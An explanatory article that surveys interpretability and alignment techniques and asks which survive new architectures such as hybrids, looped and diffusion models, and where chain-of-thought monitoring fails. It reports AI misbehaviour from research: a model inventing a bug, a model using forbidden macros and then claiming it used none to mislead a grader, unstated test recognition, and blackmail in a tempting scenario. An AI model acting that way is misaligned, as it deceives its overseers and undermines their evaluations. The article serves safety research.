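# Whether alignment and interpretability techniques survive changes in architecture and training

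## What is a language model made of, and what could change?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend. Interpretability is the study of what information a neural network holds at each stage of its computation and how that information produces an output. Both fields developed largely around transformer language models, which write text one piece at a time from left to right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, notes that researchers developed and tested the methods it covers "predominantly" on such models.

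Some developers are now replacing parts of a language model's network, while others keep the network and change how they train it. Either kind of change could break a safety technique or mean that someone has to adjust it for the new model. Judging which will happen requires some knowledge of the model's parts.

### From text to prediction

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token in the vocabulary has a learned vector, or list of numbers, called its embedding, so the five tokens of "The capital of France is" become five vectors. The network passes these vectors through a stack of layers and produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary being the next one. After successful training, it assigns "Paris" a high probability.

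The numbers that the network computes along the way, at a given layer and token position, are its activations. Interpretability researchers work above all with the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. In Pythia-2.8B, a small open transformer, that vector has 2,560 entries and passes through 32 layers. Barez and colleagues write a standard layer as two additions:

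h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attentionₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + FeedForwardₗ(h′ₗ)

Here hₗ is the residual stream after layer l. Both steps add to the stream without overwriting it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original embeddings and everything the layers have added so far, ignoring the normalisation steps that rescale the vectors. This makes transformers unusually convenient to study, because a researcher can split the sum into the contributions of single components, or add a new vector and measure how the output changes.

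Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream. It compares the current query with the key of every token so far, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted sum of the values. For example, if three tokens have the values 4, 2 and 1 (real values are vectors) and the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the head outputs 2.8 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 3.3. The next token has a new query and therefore new weights over the same stored values, so the model has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, in the KV cache. This cache grows with every token, and *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the chipmaker's overview of a family of open models, attributes attention's high resource use to that growth.

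Feed-forward layers work on each position separately. They expand the vector, apply a nonlinear function and shrink the result back to its original size. Much of a model's factual recall seems to happen in these layers. Many large models now replace the single feed-forward block with a mixture of experts, which is a set of alternative blocks and a router that activates a few of them for each token. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 512 experts per layer, of which 22 are active at a time, so each token uses about 55 billion of the model's 550 billion parameters.

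After the final layer, the model converts the last position's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

### Pretraining and post-training

The parameters of a new network start out random. In pretraining, the developer runs the network over a large body of text and adjusts the parameters so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 1.39 when the probability is 0.25 and about 0.69 when it is 0.5. NVIDIA pretrained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion tokens, the first 15 trillion chosen for diversity and the last 5 trillion for quality. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text well but does not reliably answer questions or decline requests.

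Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer applies the same next-token penalty to a much smaller set of example replies for the model to imitate. Part of refusal training happens at this stage. The developer includes harmful requests paired with replies that decline them, and may later reward the model for declining.

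In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the score. Checkable tasks don't need this second model, because a program can run the code or compare the answer with the known solution. If two out of eight attempts at a problem pass, training raises the probability of those two.

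The proportions differ between developers and have shifted over time. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA calls reinforcement learning with checkable rewards the primary stage of the model's reinforcement learning. A separate stage on software engineering follows, and RLHF comes last, to improve instruction-following and robustness. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, the company put safety environments in the same mixture as reasoning, coding and chat. It also trained more than ten specialised teacher models and used their token-by-token guidance to train the final model on text that model had generated. Here, "RL-heavy" describes training in which reinforcement learning on tasks supplies a large share of what a model learns, with no exact threshold.

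### Models with a fixed-size memory

The growing cache is the main reason developers look for alternatives to attention. A state-space model carries the past in a recurrent state, a memory of fixed size that it updates at each token. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, give the general form of such a layer:

sₜ = Aₜ sₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ

yₜ = Cₜ sₜ + Dₜ xₜ

In these equations, xₜ is the layer's input at token t, sₜ is the state and yₜ is the output. A sets how much of the old state remains, B how strongly the new input affects the state, C how the state affects the output, and D how much of the input passes straight through to the output.

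For example, suppose the matrices are single numbers, with A = 0.5, B = 1, C = 2 and D = 1. The state starts empty, and the inputs are the same three values as before, 4, 2 and 1.

| Token | Input xₜ | State sₜ | Output yₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 × 0 + 4 = 4 | 2 × 4 + 4 = 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4 | 2 × 4 + 2 = 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3 | 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 |

Each token contributes 1 to the final state of 3, because the 4 has halved twice and the 2 once. The inputs 0, 0 and 3 would also have produced a final state of 3, so a state this small cannot distinguish the two sequences. Attention would still hold the three values separately.

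Real states are far larger, and the better designs retain information selectively. Mamba, the best-known family of state-space models, computes its parameters from the input, which is why A, B, C and D carry the subscript t. If the third token sets A to 0, the state becomes 1 and retains nothing from earlier tokens. If it sets A to 1 and B to 0, the state stays at 4 and stores nothing about the third token. The dimensions NVIDIA gives for Nemotron 3 Ultra imply a state of about 2.1 million numbers in each Mamba layer, compared with 8,192 in the residual stream at one position. An attention layer of the same model stores 512 numbers per token, so its cache becomes larger than the Mamba state after roughly 4,100 tokens and keeps growing.

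A state-space model still has a residual stream, since each recurrent layer adds its output to one. Researchers can therefore look for information in both the stream and the recurrent state. Wang and Reid describe the stream as local to a token and the state as a compression of everything up to that point.

Other recurrent designs follow the same pattern with different update rules. The most important for current models is Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention that, despite its name, keeps a fixed-size state. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the report on a model that uses it, describes the update as a correction in which the layer retrieves what its state holds for the new token's key, compares that with the new value and writes the difference. Older content also decays, at separate rates for different parts of the state. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), a comparison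 of such designs, gives formulas with another number that sets how much of the difference the layer writes. For a key of length one, if the decayed state returns 3, the new value is 5 and that number is 0.5, the next lookup with the same key returns 4.

### Hybrids, loops, diffusion and agents without text

Hybrid models mix attention layers with recurrent ones. The attention layers preserve exact retrieval from long inputs, and the recurrent layers reduce memory use. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) represents the choice at each layer as a switch, set to 1 for full attention and 0 for linear attention, and fixes how many layers may keep full attention. AliceAI-Foundation has three layers of Kimi Delta Attention for each layer of full attention.

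A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, applies the same layers several times before it produces a token. The recurrence runs through the layers, whereas a state-space model's runs along the text. Part of the design's appeal is latent reasoning, in which intermediate steps stay in the activations and never appear as text. Wang and Reid (2026) studied two such models in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. Ouro runs its full stack of 48 layers four times, for a total of 192 layer applications. Huginn has two opening layers, a core of four layers that can repeat a variable number of times, and two closing layers, so sixteen repetitions give a depth of 68.

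Text-diffusion models generate text without a fixed left-to-right order. They are trained to restore tokens hidden in a passage. To write, the model starts with a row of masked positions and fills in several on each pass, so "Paris" may appear before "The capital of". Barez and colleagues point out that such a model may still contain a transformer, but that much interpretability work uses the predicted next token to tell what a model is about to do, and a diffusion model has no single next token.

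Agents that learn by reinforcement learning without text are further removed from all of these. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its network received a board position and returned probabilities for moves and an estimate of who would win. Researchers can examine such an agent's activations, but it produces no written reasoning and did not begin as a model of human language.

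### Architecture and training can change separately

A change of architecture alters which computations the network performs and where it holds information, while a change of training alters the parameters and can leave every component in place. The two often happen together, but either can happen alone. The Nemotron models have a hybrid architecture but were trained with a conventional sequence of next-token pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. An ordinary transformer can undergo any amount of reinforcement learning and keep the same layers. Text diffusion changes the training task and the order of generation, but may leave most of the architecture unchanged.

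The distinction matters in practice for safety techniques. A tool that reads the residual stream at layer 20 can still do so after further training, though the activations there may represent something different. After a change of architecture, that location may no longer exist, or there may be a new one that the tool doesn't read.

Experiments seldom cleanly separate the effects of architecture from those of training. Wang and Reid warn that their comparisons between Mamba models and other checkpoints do not isolate architecture from training, scale or competence. A clean test would train two architectures on the same data in the same way, but most published comparisons use whatever models are available.

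### What is already in use

Of the alternatives, hybrids have clearly reached large-scale use. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, a running tally of 138 published model designs, lists 23 that pair attention with linear-attention layers and nine more that pair it with Mamba or other recurrent layers. Only one design, xLSTM 7B, has no self-attention. The tally counts designs, not users, so it doesn't measure how much of the world's AI use runs on hybrids. It does mark a change from Raschka's earlier overview, *Beyond Standard LLMs*, which described classic transformers as still state of the art for text and code.

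The hybrids also include some of the largest open models. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Kimi's release announcement (2026) ranked it behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance among the models tested. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that 69 of the model's 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention and 24 use full attention. K3.1 Pro, released in November, keeps the 69 Kimi Delta Attention layers and replaces full attention in the other 24 with a sparse form. In October, NVIDIA followed its Nemotron 3 family with *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), two more models that combine Mamba, attention and mixture-of-experts layers. The tally also lists Qwen3.8 and GLM-5.3-Flash as hybrids.

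Hybrids are now common enough that it can be unclear what counts as a standard transformer. Wang and Reid's study of looped models uses Qwen3.6-27B as its standard transformer, but Raschka lists that model among the linear-attention hybrids, so "standard" in the study is best taken to mean "not looped".

The residual stream is changing as well. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses Attention Residuals, which retrieve selectively from earlier depths instead of adding everything up uniformly as a standard transformer does. The residual stream is therefore no longer the simple sum described above, though the model still has layers, positions and activations.

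Much less is public about the strongest closed models. There are open looped transformers, which are research models with a few billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, according to one report.

### Two scales for survival

Some parts of a technique can survive a change of model when others don't, so asking whether the whole technique still works is too coarse. A method is a procedure, such as training a simple classifier on activations to detect harmful requests. A finding is a fact learned with the method, for instance that harmful requests are easiest to detect in the middle layers. An artefact is an object fitted to one model, such as the trained classifier's weights.

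Each of these can carry over unchanged, carry over after refitting, or have to be rebuilt.

| | Carries over unchanged | Carries over after refitting | Has to be rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Method** | The same steps work on the new system | The steps work once someone adapts them, for example to a different component | The procedure depends on something the new system lacks |
| **Finding** | The fact holds as stated | The fact holds with different details, such as other layers or a weaker effect | The fact fails or has no counterpart, and research has to start again |
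| **Artefact** | The same object works as it is | Running the known procedure on the new model yields a working replacement | The known procedure yields nothing useful, and someone has to design a new kind of object |

Artefacts are the most fragile of the three, sometimes for trivial reasons. For example, a researcher can add a steering vector to a model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. A steering vector from the residual stream of Nemotron 3 Ultra has 8,192 entries, so it cannot be added to the stream of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which has 2,688, even though both models come from the same company and family. The method that produced the vector may still work, but someone has to run it again on the second model. Where the sizes match, as they do before and after a round of post-training on the same network, a researcher can add the old vector unchanged, but only an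 experiment can establish whether it still has the same effect.

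## What does each safety technique assume about the model?

Every safety technique relies on some property of the model. For example, a probe relies on activations being vectors of a fixed length, and a monitor that reads a model's reasoning relies on the model writing that reasoning down. A change of architecture or training threatens a technique only if it removes a property the technique relies on, so we can make a first guess at whether a technique will survive from its definition. Most of the techniques don't require a transformer, only much more general properties.

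### Probes and steering vectors

A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests whether a model's activations contain a given piece of information. Researchers collect activations h for inputs with known labels, such as true and false statements. They then fit a vector of weights w and a constant b so that

p = σ(w · h + b)

is close to 1 for one label and close to 0 for the other. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 1, 2) and b = −1, the sum is 1 and p is about 0.73.

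*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) compared seven probing methods that each take the residual stream at one layer and return a single score. None of them requires attention. But a probe does need the information to lie along a direction, so that a flat boundary can separate the two labels. If a probe fails on a new architecture, the information may be missing, or the model may encode it in a way that no flat boundary can separate. Even a successful probe may have found information that the model never uses.

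Steering gives a more direct test of use, since it changes the activations and measures what happens to the output. The usual steering vector is a difference between two averages:

v = E[h | behaviour] − E[h | no behaviour]

h ← h + αv

Paulo and colleagues used pairs of multiple-choice prompts, one ending in the answer that shows the behaviour and the other in the opposite answer. They recorded the activation at the answer letter, averaged each group, and subtracted the second average from the first to get a vector v. They then added αv to activations, with α setting the strength and sign of the change. If the averages are (3, 1) with the behaviour and (1, 2) without it, then v = (2, −1), and α = −1 moves an activation from (2, 2) to (0, 3). Subtracting the average for ordinary requests from the average for harmful requests that a model refuses gives a refusal direction.

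Steering requires the ability to change a model's activations while it runs, which outside users of a closed model do not have. It also requires a steering strength that suits the model. Paulo and colleagues did not rescale their vectors to a common length, because activation sizes differ between models and vectors of equal length have different effects. Barez and colleagues report that even within one transformer, a vector extracted from one dataset often works less well on related tasks. A weak result on a new architecture is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well the same method works on a comparable transformer.

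### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect. A lens uses the model's own output layer to turn an activation into a ranked list of words, so it can reveal things researchers didn't think to look for.

The logit lens follows from the additive structure of the residual stream. If layer l adds Fₗ(hₗ) to the stream, the model's final scores are

scores = Norm[hₗ + everything the later layers add] W_U

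where W_U, the unembedding matrix, converts a vector into a score for each token. The logit lens leaves out the later additions:

LogitLens(hₗ) = Norm[hₗ] W_U

Suppose, ignoring normalisation, that the stream has two entries, the scores for "Paris" and "London". At a middle layer the stream is (1, 2), and later layers add (3, −1). The final scores are 4 and 1, so the model answers "Paris", but the logit lens at the middle layer ranks "London" first. That ranking may reflect a real intermediate state of the computation, or it may be an error, because nothing guarantees that a middle layer uses the same coordinates as the last one.

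The tuned lens tries to correct for the difference in coordinates. It learns a matrix A and a constant b for each layer:

TunedLens(hₗ) = LogitLens(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

Training adjusts A and b until the lens's predictions match the model's final predictions as closely as possible.

Both lenses need a residual stream that accumulates block outputs. Paulo and colleagues trace this to pre-norm residual blocks, which normalise each block's input but not the running sum. The original 2017 transformer normalised the sum after every addition, and they consider it unclear whether the same reasoning holds there. So the lenses may suit a modern recurrent model with pre-norm blocks better than they suit the original transformer. The derivation does not apply as written to Kimi K3, whose Attention Residuals retrieve selectively from earlier depths, although a fitted lens might still work in practice.

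### The Jacobian lens

Training a lens to match the final answer has a drawback for anyone who wants to see the steps before the answer. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the output when a prompt calls for an unspoken intermediate step. Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, measures what an activation causes. In general form it is

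J = E[∂h_target / ∂h_source]

The source is the residual stream at some layer and token position. The target is the final-layer residual stream at that position and every later one. The derivative, or Jacobian, is a matrix that gives the change in each entry of the target for a small change in each entry of the source. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and over 1,000 prompts, which yields one matrix per layer, and then read an activation with

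lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U Norm[Jₗhₗ])

The softmax turns scores into probabilities. Setting J to the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, gives back the logit lens.

In the two-word example, suppose adding 1 to the first entry of the middle-layer stream raises the final "Paris" score by 2 on average, and adding 1 to the second entry raises both final scores by 0.5. The activation (1, 2) then gives 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 for "Paris" and 0.5 × 2 = 1 for "London". The Jacobian lens therefore ranks "Paris" first, whereas the logit lens ranked "London" first.

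Each token also has its own direction in the stream, which *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) writes as v = Jᵀu, where u is the token's readout vector in the final layer. Researchers can use these directions to steer the model as well as to read it. The same paper compares language and vision models in the space these directions span and extends the comparison to video models, so the construction can also be applied to systems that don't write text.

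The averaging is less innocent than it looks. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it. If a direction raises a word's score by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its average effect is zero and the lens misses it. They show that the leading direction of J is the one that maximises a product of three quantities:

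a × ρ_τ × ρ_c

Here a is the average size of the direction's effect, ρ_τ measures how steady the effect is across later token positions, and ρ_c measures how consistent it is across contexts. Both ρ values range from 0 to 1. On four open models, the lens's top directions scored higher than random directions on all three quantities, and the scores declined steadily down the ranking. But principal component analysis, a standard baseline, matched the lens on effect size in Qwen3-14B after the fifth direction.

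The definition requires a differentiable path from source to target and a readout that links the target to words. According to the theory of Ostrow and colleagues, the model should also have directions with consistent effects, since otherwise the average will contain little. None of these requirements involves attention, so the source could equally be a recurrent state.

### What the lens found in Claude models

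Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated the key tests on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In one example, they asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in the lens at middle layers, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the activation's "spider" component with an "ant" component and left the rest unchanged, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the answer that matched the new component in 54% of trials on Haiku and 70% on both Sonnet and Opus.

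Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of vectors that can be built with positive weights from a few of the lens's token directions, typically no more than 25. The J-space component never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations, but it had a disproportionate effect on the model's outputs. They split representations of concepts into a J-space part, with 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder, with about 93%. Swapping the J-space part brought the new concept into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

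Some computations don't depend on the J-space. After "Spanish" was swapped for "French" in the J-space, a model given a Spanish passage named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, over a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice knowledge questions.

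Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces its result through a comparison with human brain activity that people can describe, control and use for deliberate reasoning. The technical study takes no position on whether the models have subjective experience, and the safety applications do not depend on the comparison. In one test, a model working as a coding assistant failed to find a bug and decided to invent one. The lens showed "panic" at the moment of the decision and "fake" before the model had written anything suggesting deception.

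Some of these findings may depend on architecture or training even if the method does not. The lens gave readable results from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network, and mostly noise in the first third. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether early layers really lack such content or whether the lens fails to read it there. They also found the J-space in a base model, so post-training did not create it, but after post-training it also contained the assistant's reactions to what a user had written. The lens can only read concepts with single-token names. The researchers warn that a bad behaviour practised often enough could bypass the J-space, which would make the lens least useful for the most ingrained problems.

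### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features out of many. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a review of 138 studies, give the standard form. An encoder turns the activation h into feature strengths z, a decoder reconstructs the activation as ĥ = b + Dz, and training minimises

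L = E[‖h − b − Dz‖² + λΩ(z)]

The first term penalises reconstruction error. In the second, Ω(z) grows with the number or strength of the active features, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Suppose three features point in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the activation is (3, 1). Strengths of (3, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) both reconstruct it exactly. If Ω is the sum of the strengths, the penalty is 4λ for (3, 1, 0) and 3λ for (2, 0, 1), so training favours (2, 0, 1). People then try to work out what each feature stands for, usually from the inputs that activate it most.

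The formula requires only a large supply of activation vectors, which can come from the residual stream, attention outputs, feed-forward outputs or, in principle, a recurrent state. The recurrent state's size is the practical obstacle. An SAE with 65,536 features needs a decoder D with about 537 million entries for Nemotron 3 Ultra's residual stream, which has 8,192 numbers. The same design would need about 138 billion entries for the state of a single Mamba layer, which has 2.1 million numbers. A practical SAE would have to exploit the state's structure or read only part of it.

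It is also hard to tell whether an SAE has worked. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a comparison in which, in several of the settings tested, SAEs fitted to randomised networks got aggregate interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs fitted to trained networks. A good score on a new architecture is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found anything the model learned. If SAEs fail on a new architecture, it may still be possible to control the model's behaviour without them. On CLaS-Bench, which tests steering a model towards a chosen output language, a plain difference of means scored 84.5 in the residual stream and 42.3 in SAE features. The two used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

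Interventions bring a further complication. Replacing an activation with its edited reconstruction also throws away whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. The cleaner edit adds only the intended change:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Without this correction, an SAE that reconstructs a new architecture badly could seem to have strong causal effects merely because it damages the model.

### Circuits of attention heads

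A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that together produce a behaviour. Much of the classic work concerns attention heads. At position t, a head with attention weights a outputs

outputₜ = Σₛ aₜₛ W_OV hₛ

Here s runs over the current and earlier positions, and the matrix W_OV determines what the head copies.

The best-known example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences by predicting "B" after "A B … A". An early head records at each position which token came before it, so the position of "B" is marked as preceded by "A". At the second "A", a later head attends to the position with that mark and raises the score of "B". Both heads use attention to look back at individual earlier tokens. A model with only a fixed-size state may also continue repeated sequences, but it has to use a different mechanism, which the circuit diagram will not describe.

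The procedure for finding circuits is less tied to attention. Researchers disable a component, or replace its activations with those from another input, and measure the effect on the output. Barez and colleagues define a component's necessity for a behaviour as

necessity = 1 − (performance without the component / performance with it)

Gurnee and colleagues used this kind of test on the 1% of heads that best relay J-space content between positions. They planted a concept in the activations and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought. The model named the concept in 54% of trials with the heads intact and in 9% with them disabled, a necessity of about 0.83. Disabling the same number of random heads from the same layers did not impair the reports. A researcher could run this test on the layers of a Mamba model, but the finding that a few attention heads relay the content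 cannot hold there because Mamba has no attention heads. In hybrid models, the remaining attention layers can still contain such heads, but the recurrent layers also carry information between positions without using them.

### Natural language autoencoders

SAE features need interpreting, and lenses return single words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models to describe activations in ordinary prose. One model, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a token's embedding and writes a description z. A second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the squared error:

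L = E[‖h − R(z)‖²]

Here R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The method assumes that if the activation can be rebuilt from a description, the description must contain much of the activation's information.

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both begin as copies of the model under study, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer in question. Training from plain copies was unstable because the verbalizer had never received a middle-layer activation as input and produced nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained the pair on summaries of text, after which they explained 30–40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning then raised this to 60–80%.

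One audit investigated why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions indicated that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied. This led the auditors to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

The descriptions also often contain false statements. Claims about the theme of a text are more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more often true. The method takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, and each explanation is about 500 tokens long.

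This interpretability technique has the most specific requirement, because a copy of the model has to be able to write. The published recipe would not work on AlphaZero, though someone might train a separate language model to describe AlphaZero's activations. For models that can write, the trained pair may be fairly durable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw good transfer between fine-tuned versions of one model, but they did not study this carefully, and the result is not evidence about transfer to a different architecture.

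### Training on preferences and refusals

The techniques so far read or edit a finished model. RLHF changes the model itself, and it does not need to know what happens inside. It adjusts the model to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y is the model's reply and r is the score that a model of human preferences gives it. The second term penalises drift from the starting model, π_ref. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two distributions over replies are, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

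Common algorithms for this follow the policy gradient:

∇E[r] = E[r(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x)]

Each reinforcement learning update raises the probability of a sampled reply in proportion to its score, so it needs samples, a score and the probability of the whole reply. That probability is easy to compute for a left-to-right model because it is the product of the token probabilities. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 make a reply with a probability of 0.2. Transformers and state-space models both work this way, but a text-diffusion model doesn't provide token probabilities that can be multiplied like this.

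Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate preference model. It takes a prompt with a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, and minimises

−log σ(β [log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))])

At the start, π equals π_ref and the loss is about 0.69. If training moves the log-probability of the preferred reply from −20 to −18 and that of the rejected one from −18 to −20, the loss falls to about 0.51 with β = 0.1. DPO can use replies collected earlier instead of fresh samples, but it relies even more directly on the probabilities of whole replies.

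A developer who lacks these probabilities can still do preference training, for example by sampling many replies, keeping the highest-scoring ones and fine-tuning on them with the model's pretraining loss. Preference training in general therefore seems more likely to keep working when models change than any one algorithm for it.

Refusal training uses the same methods but adds the assumption that the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, including in forms that did not appear in training. It also assumes that the model takes requests. A game-playing agent with no language has no requests to refuse, so a developer would have to define forbidden actions instead.

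Gurnee and colleagues tested a training method that assumes a model reasons silently with the same representations it would use to speak. They interrupted transcripts of tasks, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that appealed to ethical principles. They tested it without interruptions on 27 cases in which an agent had fabricated a software bug. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the J-space directions for words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, so most of the gain depended on the shared representations. The training might help much less if a model's silent reasoning no longer used the representations it speaks with.

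### Monitoring written reasoning

In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or another model reads the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts, and looks for signs of misbehaviour. The method works without access to activations or gradients, but it assumes that the reasoning that matters passes through the text in a form the monitor can understand.

Transformers meet this condition only in part. Their depth is fixed, so reasoning that takes more steps than the layers allow has to continue in written tokens. Consistent with this, Gurnee and colleagues found that removing J-space content hurt performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. But transformers can still do several steps of reasoning in a single pass. When Claude Opus 4.5 read "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the values 21, 42 and 49 rose to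 the top of the lens ranking in that order, at successively later layers, without the model writing any intermediate step.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case more relevant to safety. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro, a kind of programming shortcut, in a task that forbade macros, and then set a variable declaring that it had used none. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned misleading a grader, but nothing the model wrote did. Because the descriptions often invent details, this suggests that the model intended to mislead but doesn't prove it. A monitor that read only the written reasoning could not have judged whether the model had that intent.

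### Testing outputs alone

Black-box evaluations give a model inputs and score its outputs. They work on any system that produces outputs, whatever its architecture, so they are the technique most certain to keep running after a change of paradigm. Interpreting the results also requires assuming that the model behaves in the test as it would in use.

That assumption is already doubtful for current transformers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their autoencoder to Claude Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations. On ten of them, more than 5% of transcripts showed signs that the model represented the situation as a test, and on seven of those ten the model never said so. On ordinary coding transcripts, the rate was 4%. Gurnee and colleagues showed that recognising a test can affect behaviour. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a scenario that tempts it to blackmail an executive, and it resorted to blackmail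 in none of 180 runs. After they removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it did in 13. The model still declined in most of the altered runs, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong, so recognising the test only partly explains its good behaviour.

These results came from examining the model's internals, which suggests that a new architecture could create a problem that is easy to miss. The evaluation would still work, but the tools for checking whether the model treated it as real might not. However, better access to internals does not always help in practice. Barez and colleagues cite a finding that current internal tools, such as models trained to answer questions about activations, gave automated investigators no clear advantage over testing behaviour alone.

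### What the definitions predict

The table's predictions follow from the definitions and apply to the methods, not to fitted artefacts. Experiments on other kinds of model are needed to find out how well a technique works where its requirements hold.

| Technique | What it requires | Change that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear probe** | Readable activations of a fixed size, with the information along a direction | Information held in a form that no flat boundary separates |
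| **Steering vector** | Write access to activations, and a direction with a consistent effect | Effects that vary with context, or a behaviour controlled from somewhere the vector doesn't reach |
| **Logit lens and tuned lens** | A residual stream that accumulates (pre-norm blocks), and a token readout | Layers that overwrite or reselect the stream, or outputs that aren't tokens |
| **Jacobian lens** | Derivatives from source to target, consistent average effects, and a readout tied to words | Steps without usable derivatives, or intermediate concepts with no link to the vocabulary |
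| **Sparse autoencoder** | Many activation vectors of manageable size, built from a few features at a time | Very large states, or information that doesn't split into sparse features |
| **Attention-head circuits** | Attention heads that look back at individual tokens | Replacing attention with a recurrent state |
| **Natural language autoencoder** | A model whose copies can write and can learn to read activations | A system without language |
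| **RLHF and DPO** | Preference data, replies to score or compare, and usually whole-reply probabilities | Generation in no fixed order, which makes those probabilities hard to compute |
| **Refusal training** | A trainable model that takes requests and can recognise harmful ones | Agents that act without receiving requests in language |
| **Chain-of-thought monitoring** | Important reasoning that passes through legible text | Latent reasoning, or training that makes the text unreadable or misleading |
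| **Black-box evaluation** | Outputs, and similar behaviour in tests and in use | No change of architecture, but a model that recognises tests can undermine the results |

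## Did safety methods survive earlier changes in AI?

The predictions in the last table come from definitions, but they can be partly checked against the history of AI. Between 2015 and 2022, safety and interpretability researchers moved from game-playing agents, image classifiers and older recurrent networks to transformer language models. The models in the cases below are now obsolete, but several of the methods are still used.

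### RLHF: from Atari games to chatbots

Researchers used RLHF to train simulated robots and players of Atari video games before they applied it to language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a person picked the better of two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A small separate network, the reward model, learned from these choices to supply the reward, and the agent never saw the game's score.

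On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons per task were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. The Atari games used 5,500 comparisons each, with mixed results. The agent never learned to beat the first level of Q\*bert, but on the racing game Enduro it did better than one trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. A simulated hopping robot also learned to do backflips, a behaviour that is hard to write a reward for, from 900 comparisons collected in under an hour.

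The reward model turns scores into a predicted choice:

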